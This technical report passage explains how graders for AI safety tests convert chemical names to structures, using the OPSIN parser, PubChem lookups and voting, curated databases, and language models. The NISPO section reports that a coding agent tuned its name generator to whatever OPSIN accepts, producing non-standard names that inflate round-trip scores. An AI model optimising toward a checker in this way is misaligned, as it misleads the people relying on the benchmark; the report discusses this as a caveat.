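Joining the rings is fairly easy. Numbering them is harder, because the other numbers in the name refer to positions on the combined three-ring system, which has its own numbering. For example, the nitrogen atom at position 8 of pteridine becomes position 10, where riboflavin's long side chain is attached. To find the new numbers, OPSIN lays the rings out on an idealised grid and turns the layout so that as many rings as possible lie in a horizontal row. If several layouts remain, it chooses those with the most rings in the upper right. It then numbers the atoms clockwise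 around the edge and uses further rules to decide between the remaining options. A mistake in any of these steps would put the side chain on the wrong atom. Lowe's version could make such mistakes with atoms inside a ring system and with some unusual ring shapes.

To determine spatial arrangement from a name, a parser must rank the groups around an atom. Dexibuprofen, one of ibuprofen's two mirror-image forms, is "(2S)-2-[4-(2-methylpropyl)phenyl]propanoic acid". The carbon at position 2 has four neighbours: a hydrogen and the carbons of the acid group, the ring and a methyl group. Chemists rank neighbours by atomic number, so hydrogen comes last and the three carbons tie. OPSIN then compares the atoms one step further out, which are oxygens on the acid carbon, carbons on the ring carbon and hydrogens on the methyl carbon. The acid group therefore ranks first, the ring second and the methyl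 group third. "S" means that these three run anticlockwise in that order when the hydrogen points away from the viewer.

Names can also mark a mirror-image form with (+) or (−), according to which way it rotates polarised light. No simple rule links the direction of rotation to the arrangement of the atoms, so OPSIN ignores the sign. If a list controls only one mirror-image form, the grader has to identify the form another way, such as by looking up the full name.

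### What OPSIN returns when it is unsure

OPSIN gives every result a status. According to its documentation for version 2.9.0, a WARNING means that the program generated a structure but detected a possible problem. Currently, this happens when the name appears ambiguous or when OPSIN ignored some information about spatial arrangement, and a further check shows which reason applies. A FAILURE comes with an error message and no structure.

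Lowe's 2012 version was not designed to detect ambiguous names and returned its best guess. The current version can warn of ambiguity, which is an improvement, but a name that triggers no warning may still have more than one reading.

Developers can easily miss the warnings. *ToolUniverse*, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents, includes OPSIN, but its description of the web service mentions only SUCCESS and FAILURE. A grader written from that description might discard a usable structure because it has a different status, or accept it without recording the warning. The grader should store the status and any warning with the structure, so that a chemist can review the names with warnings first.

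When a name fails, OPSIN can also read it from right to left to locate the problem. Lowe gives the invented example "1,3-dimethyl-4-unknownyl-benzene". The program can interpret everything before "unknownyl" from the left and "yl-benzene" from the right, so the problem must be "unknown". This is useful to a person correcting names by hand, and it could help a grader's developers find which terms cause most of their unresolved names.

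When Lowe added a new area of naming rules to OPSIN, he tried to make it return either the intended structure or nothing. This suits a grader, for which a wrong structure is worse than an unresolved name. But OPSIN's SUCCESS status means only that the name fits the rules, and the writer may have meant another molecule. Lowe's example is methanophenazine, a natural product whose name happens to consist of ordinary tokens. If OPSIN builds a molecule from those tokens, it gets the wrong one. Adding the whole name to the vocabulary fixes this, but someone has to notice the error first.

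### Accuracy on computer-generated names

A parser's recall is the share of names it converts, and its precision is the share of the resulting structures that are correct. In the main paper on OPSIN, Lowe and three colleagues (2011) reported a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 98.7% to 99.2%, according to Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) in *NISPO*. Software generated the names, and Lowe checked the mismatches by hand and excluded incorrect and ambiguous names before calculating precision.

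Lowe's thesis contains a harder test, without that manual clean-up. He took 30,000 random compounds from PubChem, a large public database of chemicals, and had four commercial programs name them. Each program produced between 29,301 and 29,961 usable names. OPSIN 1.2.0 converted these names back to structures, and Lowe compared their InChIs with those of the original compounds. Depending on which program had written the names, recall ranged from 96.2% to 99.0% and precision from 97.9% to 99.3%.

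Some of the errors were probably in the names. Lowe tried the names that OPSIN got wrong on two commercial parsers, ChemBioDraw and Marvin. For names written by ACD/Name, at least one of the two gave the correct structure in only 4.1% of cases. For names written by ChemBioDraw, the figure was 45.5%, perhaps because ChemBioDraw is good at reading its own output. Agreement between parsers does not prove that their structure is correct, though. Some of the starting structures contained amino acids with no defined spatial arrangement. ACD/Name gave these their plain names, and all three parsers then added the arrangement usual in nature, which did not match the original.

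Runcie and colleagues recently ran the largest test, using about 103 million molecules from PubChem and the systematic names listed there, which come from the commercial program Lexichem. OPSIN 2.9.0 recovered the original structure, including its spatial arrangement, from 99.0% of the names, but not for the remaining million or so molecules.

*SpecMol* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a much smaller comparison. Of 100 systematic names, OPSIN converted 98 correctly and GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, converted 28.

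### Why the round-trip test flatters the parser

Runcie and colleagues use a round-trip test. Software converts a structure to a name, the parser converts the name back to a structure, and a program checks whether it matches the original. The starting structure serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to work out answers in advance, which makes it possible to test 103 million molecules.

The result depends on both the naming software and the parser. If the naming software writes a bad name, the error counts against the parser. If both programs misapply a rule in the same way, the parser returns the right structure even though a chemist would read the name differently. This second problem is more serious for a grader because the score doesn't reveal it.

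OPSIN can parse names that depart from normal usage, including some written by NISPO, a free program that generates systematic names. An OpenAI coding agent running GPT-5.5 wrote all of NISPO's code, with instructions from a researcher. The agent's main goal was to produce names that OPSIN would convert back to the starting structure, and it could consult OPSIN's source code. NISPO reached 98.1% on the same 103 million molecules, not far behind Lexichem. But it leaves the final "e" off some words and uses laboratory abbreviations, which are not standard, because OPSIN accepts both. Runcie and colleagues advise against using NISPO where names must follow the IUPAC rules strictly.

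The choice of molecules also raises the score. Runcie and colleagues included only molecules with at most 50 atoms other than hydrogen, made from ten common elements. Each had to contain carbon and be a single connected molecule, without isotopic labels. This excludes hydrates, mixtures, salts written as separate ions (such as sodium acetylsalicylate) and compounds containing a metal (such as vitamin B12). Control lists cover many of these forms, so a grader will encounter types of names that this test did not include.

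Most importantly, software generated the names. Lowe cites a study by Eller, who judged 26% of the names in a sample from the published literature to be formally unacceptable, compared with about 1% of software-generated names. A parser that does well on software-generated names may do much worse on names from the literature.

The same method is more convincing for grading names that a language model has written. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2026) argue in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* that requiring an exact match with the PubChem name is too strict, because a molecule can have several valid names. A parser lets the grader accept all of them.

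### Names that people write

Lowe's patent test comes closer to real use. He extracted 248,846 different names from the headings of US patent applications filed in 2011 and ran three parsers on them. Each parser produced structures for at most about 200,000 names, or roughly 80%. Lowe expected at least 10% of the names to be extraction errors or too vague to convert, which would account for part of the shortfall. He had no correct structures to compare with, so the test doesn't measure how many of the conversions were right.

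*Graph isomorphism-based algorithm for cross-checking chemical and crystallographic descriptions* used OPSIN 2.4.0 to parse names that crystallographers had entered in data files. Before parsing, a script removed stray quotation marks and final full stops, deleted statements about the proportions of mixtures, rewrote superscripts and corrected common misspellings such as "napthalen" for "naphthalen". A grader needs a similar script, since a model's answer may have bold type, bullet points or special characters inside or next to a name.

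In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025), a chain of converters that combined OPSIN with database lookup correctly resolved 1,509 of 1,724 mentions of names in chemistry papers, or 87.5%. It found no structure for 182, mostly shorthand formulas for reagents, and returned a wrong one for the other 33. The comparison ignored spatial arrangement, so a stricter check could only have lowered the score. The mentions covered only 190 different names, so a few frequent names could shift the result considerably.

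These tests differ too much to combine into a single figure. A parser can realistically convert around 99% of well-formed systematic names for ordinary organic molecules. The rate could be far lower for the names that people and models write in their answers, so developers of a grader should measure it on a sample of the answers they grade.

### Commercial parsers

Several companies sell parsers, including Chemaxon, ACD/Labs and OpenEye, but they have published little about how these work. The exception is Name=Struct, the parser inside ChemBioDraw. It is more lenient than OPSIN and is meant to handle names with small mistakes and names that break the official rules. At each point in a name it takes the longest token it recognises, allows almost any punctuation between tokens, and uses the surrounding text to choose among possible meanings. Lowe thought this leniency would help with unusual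 names but would inevitably produce more wrong structures.

Neither OPSIN nor ChemBioDraw was clearly better in Lowe's measurements. OPSIN converted slightly more of the patent names as printed, but many of ChemBioDraw's failures were due to a bug with Greek letters and similar characters. Once Lowe had run the names through OPSIN's clean-up step, ChemBioDraw converted slightly more. OPSIN converted clearly more than Chemaxon's Marvin with or without the clean-up. Marvin also got the spatial arrangement wrong for a large share of the computer-generated names, apparently because it had trouble matching an "R" or "S" to the right atom.

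All of these products have changed since 2012, so the ranking may be out of date. A more lasting finding is that parsers differ in which names they accept. *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* used both OPSIN and a Chemaxon converter for this reason, and treated a name as non-systematic only if neither program recognised it. Buying a parser does not remove the need for manual work. *Building an R&D chemical registration system* describes a laboratory that used ACD/Labs' software to convert its old records and still had to spend considerable time correcting structures.

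### The limits of the vocabulary

OPSIN's vocabulary includes many trivial names, such as "benzoic acid", partly because the IUPAC rules use them as building blocks. Lowe's version even included "vitamin C", but the vocabulary covers only a small selection of trivial names. According to the documentation for version 2.9.0, OPSIN still doesn't support most alkaloids and terpenoids, two large families of natural products that include quinine and menthol.

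In December 2011, Lowe examined a week of requests to OPSIN's website. The great majority of failures came from unrecognised trivial names (such as drug names), misspellings, names in other languages, and entries that were not names, such as formulas. Few were due to gaps in the naming rules. If the answers a grader receives are similar, better rules would resolve only a few more names.

To add a trivial name, a developer has to supply its structure and decide which suffixes the name can take and how the structure's atoms are numbered, so that names derived from it also work. The correct structure may be unclear, because databases often attach the same trivial name to structures that differ slightly in spatial arrangement.

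OPSIN is more flexible about spelling than about vocabulary. It accepts "sulphuric", names with missing spaces, and many names without their final "e", such as the German "pyridin". It does not correct typing errors. Lowe built a trial version of this feature but left it out because he doubted it was accurate enough to run unsupervised. Names in other languages mostly fail. French, for example, puts the word for "acid" first, and adding the German "chlor" to the vocabulary would have made some English names ambiguous.

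## Looking names up in PubChem and other databases

A database lookup can handle many of the trivial and brand names that parsers fail on. The database stores names with the structures people have submitted for them, and a search returns whatever structures are stored under the name. The search applies no naming rules, so it doesn't check whether a structure matches the name. If the only record for "aspirin" contained the structure of caffeine, a search for aspirin would return caffeine.

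PubChem, run by the US National Institutes of Health, is the obvious place to start. Chemical suppliers, laboratories and other databases, known as depositors, send it their records, and it keeps each submission in a collection called Substance. Software then standardises the structures and stores each distinct one in a second collection, Compound, under a number called the CID. *PubChem chemical structure standardization* (Hähnke, Kim and Bolton, 2018) describes the standardisation process. According to PubChemPy's *PUG REST*, Substance holds over 300 million records and Compound over 100 million.

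### A query for aspirin

Programs can search PubChem through PUG-REST, a web service. Each request specifies an input, an operation and an output format. To look up aspirin, a program gives the name "aspirin" as the input, asks for matching compound ID numbers (CIDs) and chooses plain text as the format. The reply is a single number, 2244, in the IUPAC FAIR Chemistry Cookbook's tutorial *Accessing PubChem through PUG-REST*. Further requests return the formula, the SMILES string or the InChIKey that a grader needs for its list check.

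The same search accepts CAS numbers, because depositors submit them as synonyms. A CAS number in PubChem is therefore only as reliable as the depositors who supplied it. In Zheng Lab's *Lecture 4*, a programming class on chemical identifiers, the first eight synonyms for compound 2244 (aspirin) include "50-78-2", "2-Acetoxybenzoic acid" and "2-(Acetyloxy)benzoic acid". Listing both systematic names under one compound solves the problem of the two equally correct names, at least for aspirin.

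### When several records match

Aleve is a brand of painkiller whose active ingredient is naproxen sodium. In the Cookbook's example, a search for "aleve" returns three CIDs, which are for naproxen, naproxen sodium, and the ion that forms when the salt dissolves in water, in that order. People use the brand name for all three.

Many programs keep only the first result. Zheng Lab's code does this, and so does the aspirin example in Volkamer Lab's *T013 · Data acquisition from PubChem*. This is harmless for aspirin, which has one result, but for Aleve it returns naproxen instead of the salt in the tablets. If a control list named only naproxen sodium, a grader that required an exact match would produce a false negative. The grader should therefore check every result. If only some match the list, it can pass the name to a chemist.

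PubChem matches the complete name by default. A program can also request records whose names only contain the query, but this is risky for a grader. The Cookbook's partial search for "aleve" returned seven records, including combination products containing other drugs. One record was for diclofenac sodium, a different painkiller, because a gel containing it also has "Aleve" in its name. *Accessing PubChem through PUG-REST* (Kim, 2023) shows another run of the same tutorial, which returned only six records, without diclofenac and in a different order.

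Results for a complete name can change too. An older version of *Getting started*, a guide to PubChemPy, a Python package for searching PubChem, shows four results for "glucose", with compound 79025 first. In the newer guide, the same search returns only compound 5793. PubChemPy's *Searching* explains that the four results differed in spatial arrangement, and that PubChem's staff have since chosen one as the correct result for the name. A program that kept the first result would have switched structures without any change to its code. If the grader compared only the first 14 characters of the InChIKey, the switch should not affect its verdict.

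### When nothing comes back

If PubChem has no record for a name, PUG-REST returns a 404 ("not found") error. Other errors don't show whether the name is in the database. According to PubChem's *Programmatic Access*, the service stops any request that takes longer than 30 seconds, and it may return a 503 error during maintenance or when it is too busy. The 503 reply may be a web page instead of the format the program asked for.

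Some software distinguishes a name that wasn't found from a request that failed. Swain's *PubChemPy* returns an empty list for "not found" but raises separate errors for a busy server and a timeout. chemistry-tools, another Python package, has a specific error for the 404 code, and Docs.rs' *pubchem 0.1.1*, a Rust package, has one for PubChem's "not found" message.

Zheng Lab's class code handles failed lookups less carefully. If PubChem fails for any reason, the code tries a second service, and if that fails too, it returns an empty value. The class ran the code on eight CAS numbers from a laboratory inventory, and one came back without a structure. The output doesn't show whether both services lacked the number or one of them was briefly unavailable.

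Recording a failed lookup as "not found" can change the score in a safety test. If PubChem is unavailable for 50 of 1,000 lookups and the grader records those 50 names as "not found", grading the same answers the next day, with PubChem available, could produce a higher count of dangerous answers.

The grader should wait and retry after a timeout or a 503 error. If the lookup keeps failing, it should record a failed lookup rather than an unresolved name. It should also check the status code before reading the reply, because errors can arrive as ordinary text that could be stored as a structure by mistake. The IUPAC FAIR Chemistry Cookbook shows a badly formed request that returns an error code and an explanation where the answer would normally be.

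### Putting names to a vote

Depositors often disagree about what a name means, and some submit text that isn't a name at all. *PubChem synonym filtering process using crowdsourcing* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports "N/A" as a synonym on 6,869 substance records and "NULL" on 4,610. PubChem has too many records to check by hand, so it treats each pairing of a name with a structure as a vote.

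Software first converts all names to capitals and all brackets to round ones, so that trivial differences don't split the vote. It then settles disagreements within each depositor's records. If a depositor has attached one name to several structures, it gets a vote only if at least 60% of them are the same. Each depositor gets at most one vote, however many records it submitted.

The software then compares the depositors' votes. If at least 60% are for the same structure, that structure gets the name. Otherwise, the software repeats the process with a looser definition of "same":

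1. The structures must match exactly, including isotopes and spatial arrangement.
2. Isotopes no longer matter.
3. For salts and mixtures, only the main component has to match, including its isotopes.
4. Only the main component has to match, and its isotopes no longer matter.
5. The whole structures must match, but neither isotopes nor spatial arrangement matters.
6. Only the main component has to match, and neither isotopes nor spatial arrangement matters.

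If no structure reaches 60% in any round, PubChem drops the name from its filtered list. If a name occurs on only one record, PubChem keeps it without a vote.

The main component must contain carbon and make up at least 70% of the non-hydrogen atoms, counting each distinct component once. In naproxen sodium, naproxen has 17 of the 18 such atoms, so it qualifies. In hydroxyzine pamoate, hydroxyzine has 26 and pamoate has 29, so neither qualifies. A rule that simply kept the largest component would wrongly keep the pamoate.

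### Sixty per cent or seventy

Kim and colleagues compared thresholds of 60% and 70%. Suppose ten depositors use the invented brand name "Examplol". Six attach it to aspirin, and the other four to caffeine, menthol, vanillin and glucose. At 60%, aspirin wins in the first round. At 70%, six votes are not enough, and the later rounds don't help because the other four molecules are unrelated to aspirin, so PubChem would drop the name.

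If the tenth depositor had submitted carbon-13-labeled aspirin instead of glucose, the first round at 70% would still fail. The second round ignores isotopes, so aspirin would have seven votes and pass. Both forms of aspirin would keep the name, and a search for "Examplol" would return two records. This is why a search can return several results even after filtering.

Kim and colleagues tested the thresholds on PubChem's data from June 2017, which contained about 137.6 million different names. Only 900,753 of them had more than one structure after standardisation. The table shows what happened to those names when each depositor had one vote.

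| Result of the vote | 60% threshold | 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Name assigned to one exact structure | 395,914 | 246,520 |
| Name kept for several related structures | 278,025 | 353,536 |
| Name removed | 226,814 | 300,697 |

PubChem uses the 60% threshold, which settled more names. It removed a quarter of the disputed names but kept 99.8% of all names. The 99.8% figure is not very informative, because about 94% of the names occurred only once. Most of those were catalogue numbers, database codes or systematic names written by software. Common names and brand names, which people search for most, appear in more depositors' records, so they are more open to disagreement.

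Some familiar names remained ambiguous after the vote. "Vitamin B12" had 22 compound records, including mixtures and versions with different spatial arrangements. Kim and colleagues also tried giving depositors a vote for every structure they submitted. At the 60% threshold, this removed 234,216 names instead of 226,814, so the choice of threshold mattered more than the voting rule.

### When the majority is wrong

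The vote measures agreement rather than accuracy. Kim and colleagues warn that depositors often copy from each other, so one mistake can collect several votes. Suppose two depositors correctly attach a brand name to ibuprofen. A third attaches it to 2-phenylpropionic acid, the similar molecule that the USEtox tutorial confused with ibuprofen, and two more copy the error. The wrong structure wins with three of the five votes, exactly 60%.

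With a 70% threshold, neither structure would win and PubChem would drop the name, which is better for a grader. PubChem also publishes the unfiltered names, so a grader's developers could rerun the vote at that threshold. They would lose some correct names, and a mistake that enough depositors had copied would still win.

When someone reports an error and the right structure is known, PubChem whitelists the correct pairing of name and structure, which overrides the vote. If the right structure isn't known, it blacklists the wrong pairing. Both lists depend on someone noticing the error, which is more likely for glucose than for an obscure research chemical.

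PubChem's main website search uses these lists, but Entrez, an older search system, does not, so the two can return different results for the same name. A grader should record which tool it used.

### Databases with curators

Specialists check the names and structures in other databases. One of these is DSSTox (Distributed Structure-Searchable Toxicity), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) maintains and makes available through the CompTox Chemicals Dashboard website. DSSTox covers more than a million substances, far fewer than PubChem. Its curators try to give each substance one preferred name, one CAS number and one structure, and to resolve any conflict between them.

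DSSTox gives each record one of five curation levels. Experts have reviewed the records in levels 1 and 2, which make up only a small share of the database. Software assembled the records in levels 3 to 5 from other databases, with fewer cross-checks at each successive level. A level 5 record may rest on a single public source and is not much better evidence than an ordinary PubChem record, so a grader should store the level with each result.

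The dashboard's batch search also flags Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) numbers with an incorrect check digit and recognises many that CAS has withdrawn. It warns when a synonym belongs to more than one substance, while PubChem just returns several records.

CAS has a free website, CAS Common Chemistry, which covers about half a million substances. The full CAS registry has more than 200 million, but the free site includes most everyday chemicals. Because CAS assigns the numbers, its site is the best free source for checking which substance a number belongs to. A number that isn't there may still be valid. The licence allows only non-commercial use, so a company should check the terms before it copies the data into a grader.

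The Chemical Identifier Resolver of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) works out whether the input could be a SMILES string, an InChIKey, a CAS number or a name, then tries the suitable methods in turn. For names, these include the OPSIN parser and a search of the resolver's own index, so it can handle new systematic names as well as familiar trivial ones. Structures from OPSIN and structures from the index need different checks. The plain-text reply doesn't show which method produced the result, but the XML reply does, so a grader should request XML.

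When Zheng Lab asked the resolver for aspirin's CAS number, it returned six. All six pass the check-digit test, but 50-78-2 is the current number and the others appear to have been withdrawn. The extra numbers can help a grader recognise an old number in an answer, but a program that treats the whole reply as a single number would find no match.

The class also compared the InChIKeys that PubChem and the resolver returned for caffeine, ibuprofen and acetaminophen. The keys were identical, but the program reported no matches because the resolver had put the label "InChIKey=" in front of each key and PubChem had not. In a grader, this bug would make every comparison with the control list fail. Developers can catch it by putting aspirin on a test list and checking that the grader finds it.

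| Source | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| PubChem | Over 100 million compounds, with many brand names and catalogue numbers | Depends on depositors; the vote removes some conflicts but can keep a popular error |
| DSSTox | More than a million substances | High for records that experts have reviewed, lower for the rest |
| CAS Common Chemistry | About half a million substances | High, especially for CAS numbers |
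| NCI resolver | Names in its index, plus systematic names that OPSIN can parse | Varies with the method that produced the result |

No source in the table is best on both accuracy and coverage. A grader that used only the curated databases would make fewer wrong matches but leave more names unresolved. Some software, such as Müller's MoleculeResolver, queries several of these services and compares the results.

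### Freezing and dating a local copy

A grader that searches live databases can score the same answer differently from one month to the next, because the databases may change. This makes it hard to compare AI models tested at different times. Downloading the data once and using that copy for every model avoids this problem.

A local copy also avoids PubChem's request limit and outages. PubChem asks programs to send no more than five requests per second, so 10,000 names would take at least 33 minutes with one request each, and several times longer if each name needed separate requests for its structure and key. Searching locally also keeps the names in a model's hazardous answers off outside servers. PubChemPy's documentation recommends downloads for large jobs and local tools for confidential work.

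PubChem offers both filtered and unfiltered names as bulk files. Developers should download the names and the matching structures on the same day, because a newer file of names may refer to compounds that an older file of structures doesn't contain. They should save the original files with the download date and a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, so they can check later whether the files have changed.

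Developers should then load the files into a local database and clean up the names in the same way as the names from the answers. The database should keep every structure for a name to avoid repeating the first-result problem. Developers should record corrections in a separate, dated file, with who made each one and why, because if they edited the download directly, nobody could later tell PubChem's errors from theirs.

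The local copy may give different results from the live service, because PubChem's staff choose the result for some common names and the bulk files may not include all of those choices. Developers can look up a few hundred names in both on the day of the download and compare the results.

Anyone using DSSTox should note the release and keep the curation levels. The NCI resolver is a web service, so the practical option is to save each reply with its date and the method that produced it. The saved replies serve as the local copy for those names, but any new name requires a live request.

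Kim and colleagues also deposited the unfiltered data from their study in Zenodo, a public research archive, so anyone can repeat their vote on the same data. However, the data date from June 2017 and lack the names depositors have added since, including those of newer medicines.

Any frozen copy goes out of date, so developers need to replace it from time to time. They should then regrade the old answers with the new copy and check every verdict that changes, because some changes will be corrections and others will be new errors. If they publish scores from the new copy, they should regrade older models' answers with it too, so all the scores come from the same data.

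## Conversion by language models

A language model can return a structure for almost any name, including names that a parser rejects and a database doesn't contain. It writes the SMILES string a small piece at a time, choosing pieces that are likely to follow what came before. This process doesn't check that the finished string matches the name. How much a grader can trust the result depends on how the model produced it.

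### Recall, working out and tool use

A model can recall the structure for a familiar name. The name "aspirin" and its SMILES string appear together on many web pages, so a model trained on those pages has probably memorised the pair. Recall is less reliable for names that are rarer in the training text.

For a systematic name, the model can also work through the parts, as OPSIN does. But OPSIN follows fixed rules, while a language model relies only on patterns it learned from examples and can misapply them. It can also combine this method with recall, by recalling a ring system and working out the groups attached to it. The output looks the same in each case, so a grader can't tell how the model produced it.

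The third option is for the model to call a parser or a database. The structure then comes from the tool, along with any warning or error code, and the model only has to extract the name and pass it on. A model may usefully correct "asprin" to "aspirin" before a search, but it may also change a position number, or skip the search and answer from memory. The grader should therefore log every call and take the structure directly from the tool's reply, because the model could miscopy it.

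### Why a wrong structure raises no alarm

One correct SMILES string for aspirin is CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O. If a model instead writes CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC(=C1)C(=O)O, the acid group is one carbon further round the ring, and the molecule is 3-acetyloxybenzoic acid. Chemistry software accepts both strings because every ring and bracket closes and no atom has too many bonds. Both molecules also have the same formula, C9H8O4. If aspirin were on the control list, this error would cause a false negative.

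Software rejects only strings that can't describe a molecule, such as CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=CC(=O)O, in which the digit 1 opens a ring that never closes. OPSIN can also return a wrong molecule, but it stops with an error message when it can't interpret part of a name, whereas a language model can keep writing.

Most wrong answers are still valid molecules, so they pass the software's check. *BioMatrix* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several models on systematic names. GPT-4, an older model, wrote a valid molecule for 84.2% of the names but the correct one for only 3.3%, so about four in five of its answers were valid but wrong. Claude 3 Opus wrote valid molecules for 90.2% of the names and correct ones for 17.7%.

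Better models make fewer errors, but their errors can be even harder to notice. Pei and colleagues' model, BioMatrix, gave the right structure for 92.83% of the names and a valid one for 99.75%. At those rates, it would give about 717 wrong answers for 10,000 names, and software would reject only about 25 of them as invalid.

Changing the notation doesn't solve this. SELFIES is an alternative to SMILES in which any sequence of the permitted symbols describes a valid molecule. A version of BioMatrix that wrote SELFIES produced valid molecules slightly more often (99.82%) but the correct ones less often (83.10%).

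### Reading the name and writing the structure

To convert a chemical name correctly, a model has to interpret the name and then write the structure. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) found in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* that GPT-5 often failed at the second step.

In one test, GPT-5 received the systematic names of 9,201 molecules that depositors had added to PubChem in the last three months of 2025. Because these were added after GPT-5's release, the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training, so the test mostly measured its ability to work out structures rather than recall them. The molecules were fairly simple, with 10 to 30 atoms other than hydrogen and at most three rings. The set excluded salts, mixtures, and molecules with isotopic labels or specified stereochemistry.

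GPT-5 ran without tools and at low reasoning effort, a setting that reduces how much the model reasons before it answers. A program converted the model's structure and the correct one to canonical form and counted only exact matches. GPT-5 got 43.7% right when it had to write SMILES.

Given the same names, the model got 71.0% right when it listed the atoms and bonds in MolJSON, a format the researchers designed for this, instead of writing SMILES. In MolJSON, each atom has a label and an element, and each bond has the labels of its two atoms and a bond type. Aspirin takes 13 atoms and 13 bonds, because the format leaves out most hydrogens. The entries can be in any order, whereas to write SMILES the model has to choose a path through the molecule, open and close each branch at the right point, and keep track of which atoms each ring digit joins.

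The names were the same, so the gap of 27 percentage points comes from the output format. GPT-5 often worked out the molecule but failed to write it in SMILES. Even when Runcie and colleagues gave GPT-5 the complete list of atoms and bonds, with no name to interpret, it wrote the correct SMILES for only 48.3% of the molecules.

With the list format, 29% of the names were still converted incorrectly, and fused rings account for many of those errors. In a separate test, GPT-5 had to count the bonds between two halogen atoms, such as chlorine or fluorine, in a molecule. Given names, it answered correctly for 96.9% of molecules without fused rings but only 66.2% of those with them. Given MolJSON, it scored 98.5% on both groups, so it could count the bonds but had difficulty interpreting fused-ring names like riboflavin's.

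A grader that uses a model for conversion should therefore ask it for atoms and bonds and let chemistry software produce the SMILES string and the InChIKey. MolJSON doesn't yet record spatial arrangement, so this won't work if a list covers only one mirror-image form, as in the carvone example.

The model shouldn't write the InChI itself. Runcie and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, for an InChI in 2,100 questions. Only 36 of its answers were valid InChIs, 30 of those described methane, and none was correct. Asking for an InChIKey is even worse, because a model that hasn't memorised the key will almost certainly get it wrong.

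### Scores for general and specialised models

*Chem-R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on 100 systematic names, again counting exact matches. GPT-4o converted 2% of the names to the right SMILES, and Gemini 2.5 Pro converted 33%. Because the sample is so small, Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily have scored anywhere from 25% to 43% on another 100 names of the same kind.

Their own model, Chem-R, scored 47%. It has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size. Its training began with chemistry examples that included about 920,000 pairs of names and structures. A later stage taught it to reason step by step.

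The early examples mattered much more than the reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained the model, leaving out one stage at a time, and averaged its scores for converting names to SMILES and SMILES to names. The full model averaged 49%. Without the first stage, the average fell to 14%. Without the reasoning stage, it rose to 53%, but this difference is too small to mean much on this number of names.

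Some programs only translate chemical names. STOUT, which Rajan, Zielesny and Steinbeck published in 2021, treats SMILES strings and systematic names as two languages and uses machine translation to convert between them. Wang and colleagues give its score as 70%, a figure they took from a 2023 paper.

BioMatrix has only 4 billion parameters. Its developers further trained a general language model, Qwen3, on 304.4 billion tokens (pieces of text or data) that included scientific text, molecules and proteins. They then tuned it on 80 tasks, including name conversion. A version with 1.7 billion parameters still converted 87.22% of the names correctly.

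| Model | Kind of model | Right structures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 2% | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 9% | Wang and colleagues |
| ether0 | Chemistry | 29% | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 33% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5, writing SMILES | General | 43.7% | Runcie and colleagues |
| Chem-R | Chemistry | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
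| STOUT | Name translator | 70% | Wang and colleagues, from an earlier paper |
| GPT-5, listing atoms and bonds | General | 71.0% | Runcie and colleagues |
| BioMatrix | Chemistry and biology | 92.8% | Pei and colleagues |

The three sources used different chemical names, so small differences between rows from different sources mean little. The large gap between BioMatrix and the general models is probably real, but it partly reflects BioMatrix's tuning for this kind of question. BioMatrix still scores below the roughly 99% that OPSIN reaches on software-generated names.

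The scores for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are out of date because OpenAI and Google have since released several stronger models. GPT-5 might also have scored higher with more reasoning effort. The scores show how quickly general models improved and which kinds of names caused trouble, but they are not a reliable guide to the error rate of a model from late 2026. Developers should measure that rate with the model and settings they plan to use, on names whose structures they already know.

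All the scores are for systematic names, so they don't measure how often a model recalls the right structure for a trivial or brand name. A grader will probably need to convert trivial and brand names more often than systematic ones.

### Asking a model to confirm a structure

A grader can also use a language model to check whether a structure from another converter fits the name. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, found that the models they tested were poor at this, although it looks easier than conversion.

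The test set ChemIDBench covers 896 approved drugs and gives each one a trivial name, a systematic name and a SMILES string. It was used to test seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of which had extra training in chemistry. In one test, the models received a SMILES string and the name of a different drug with a similar structure, and had to say whether the two referred to the same molecule. They rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of these wrong pairs, but were much better at rejecting obvious mismatches.

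A model could score badly on this test simply because it tends to answer "yes". A two-choice test avoids that problem by having the model pick the right name from two candidates. Accuracy on it was still only 56.4% to 73.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

If a converter returned slightly wrong structures for 100 names, such as 2-phenylpropionic acid for ibuprofen, a judge that performed as these models did would reject between 18 and 43 of them and approve the rest. Many conversion errors are of this kind, with one group missing or in the wrong place, so the judge would be weakest on the errors it is most needed to catch.

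The models also tended to answer from the name rather than the structure. Saadi and Wang gave them one drug's SMILES string with another drug's name and asked what the molecule was. The models identified it as the named drug in 60.4% to 86.8% of cases and as the drug in the SMILES string in at most 1%. Their answers about what the drug treats also mostly followed the name. A judge could therefore approve the wrong structure for ibuprofen and describe ibuprofen accurately without having used the structure.

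Hiding the name from the judge doesn't help much. When given only a drug's SMILES string, the five general models named the drug correctly at most 0.8% of the time, and the two chemistry models did so 6.9% and 8.0% of the time. The five general models included one with 72 billion parameters, so size made little difference.

Even the chemistry training helped little with trivial names. Saadi and Wang tested whether a model's internal representation of a drug's name, the numbers it computes as it processes the name, could be used to pick out the same drug's SMILES string from all 896. For systematic names, the success rate rose from 3.9% in one general model to 15.0% in the chemistry model built from it. For trivial names, it rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. A model that converts systematic names well may therefore still be poor at converting trivial ones.

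The general models tested all date from 2024 and are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may reject far more wrong pairs. The main benchmark also limited answers to 40 tokens, which left no room to work through a structure. The figures are most relevant to developers who want a small open model as the judge, perhaps to run on their own computers.

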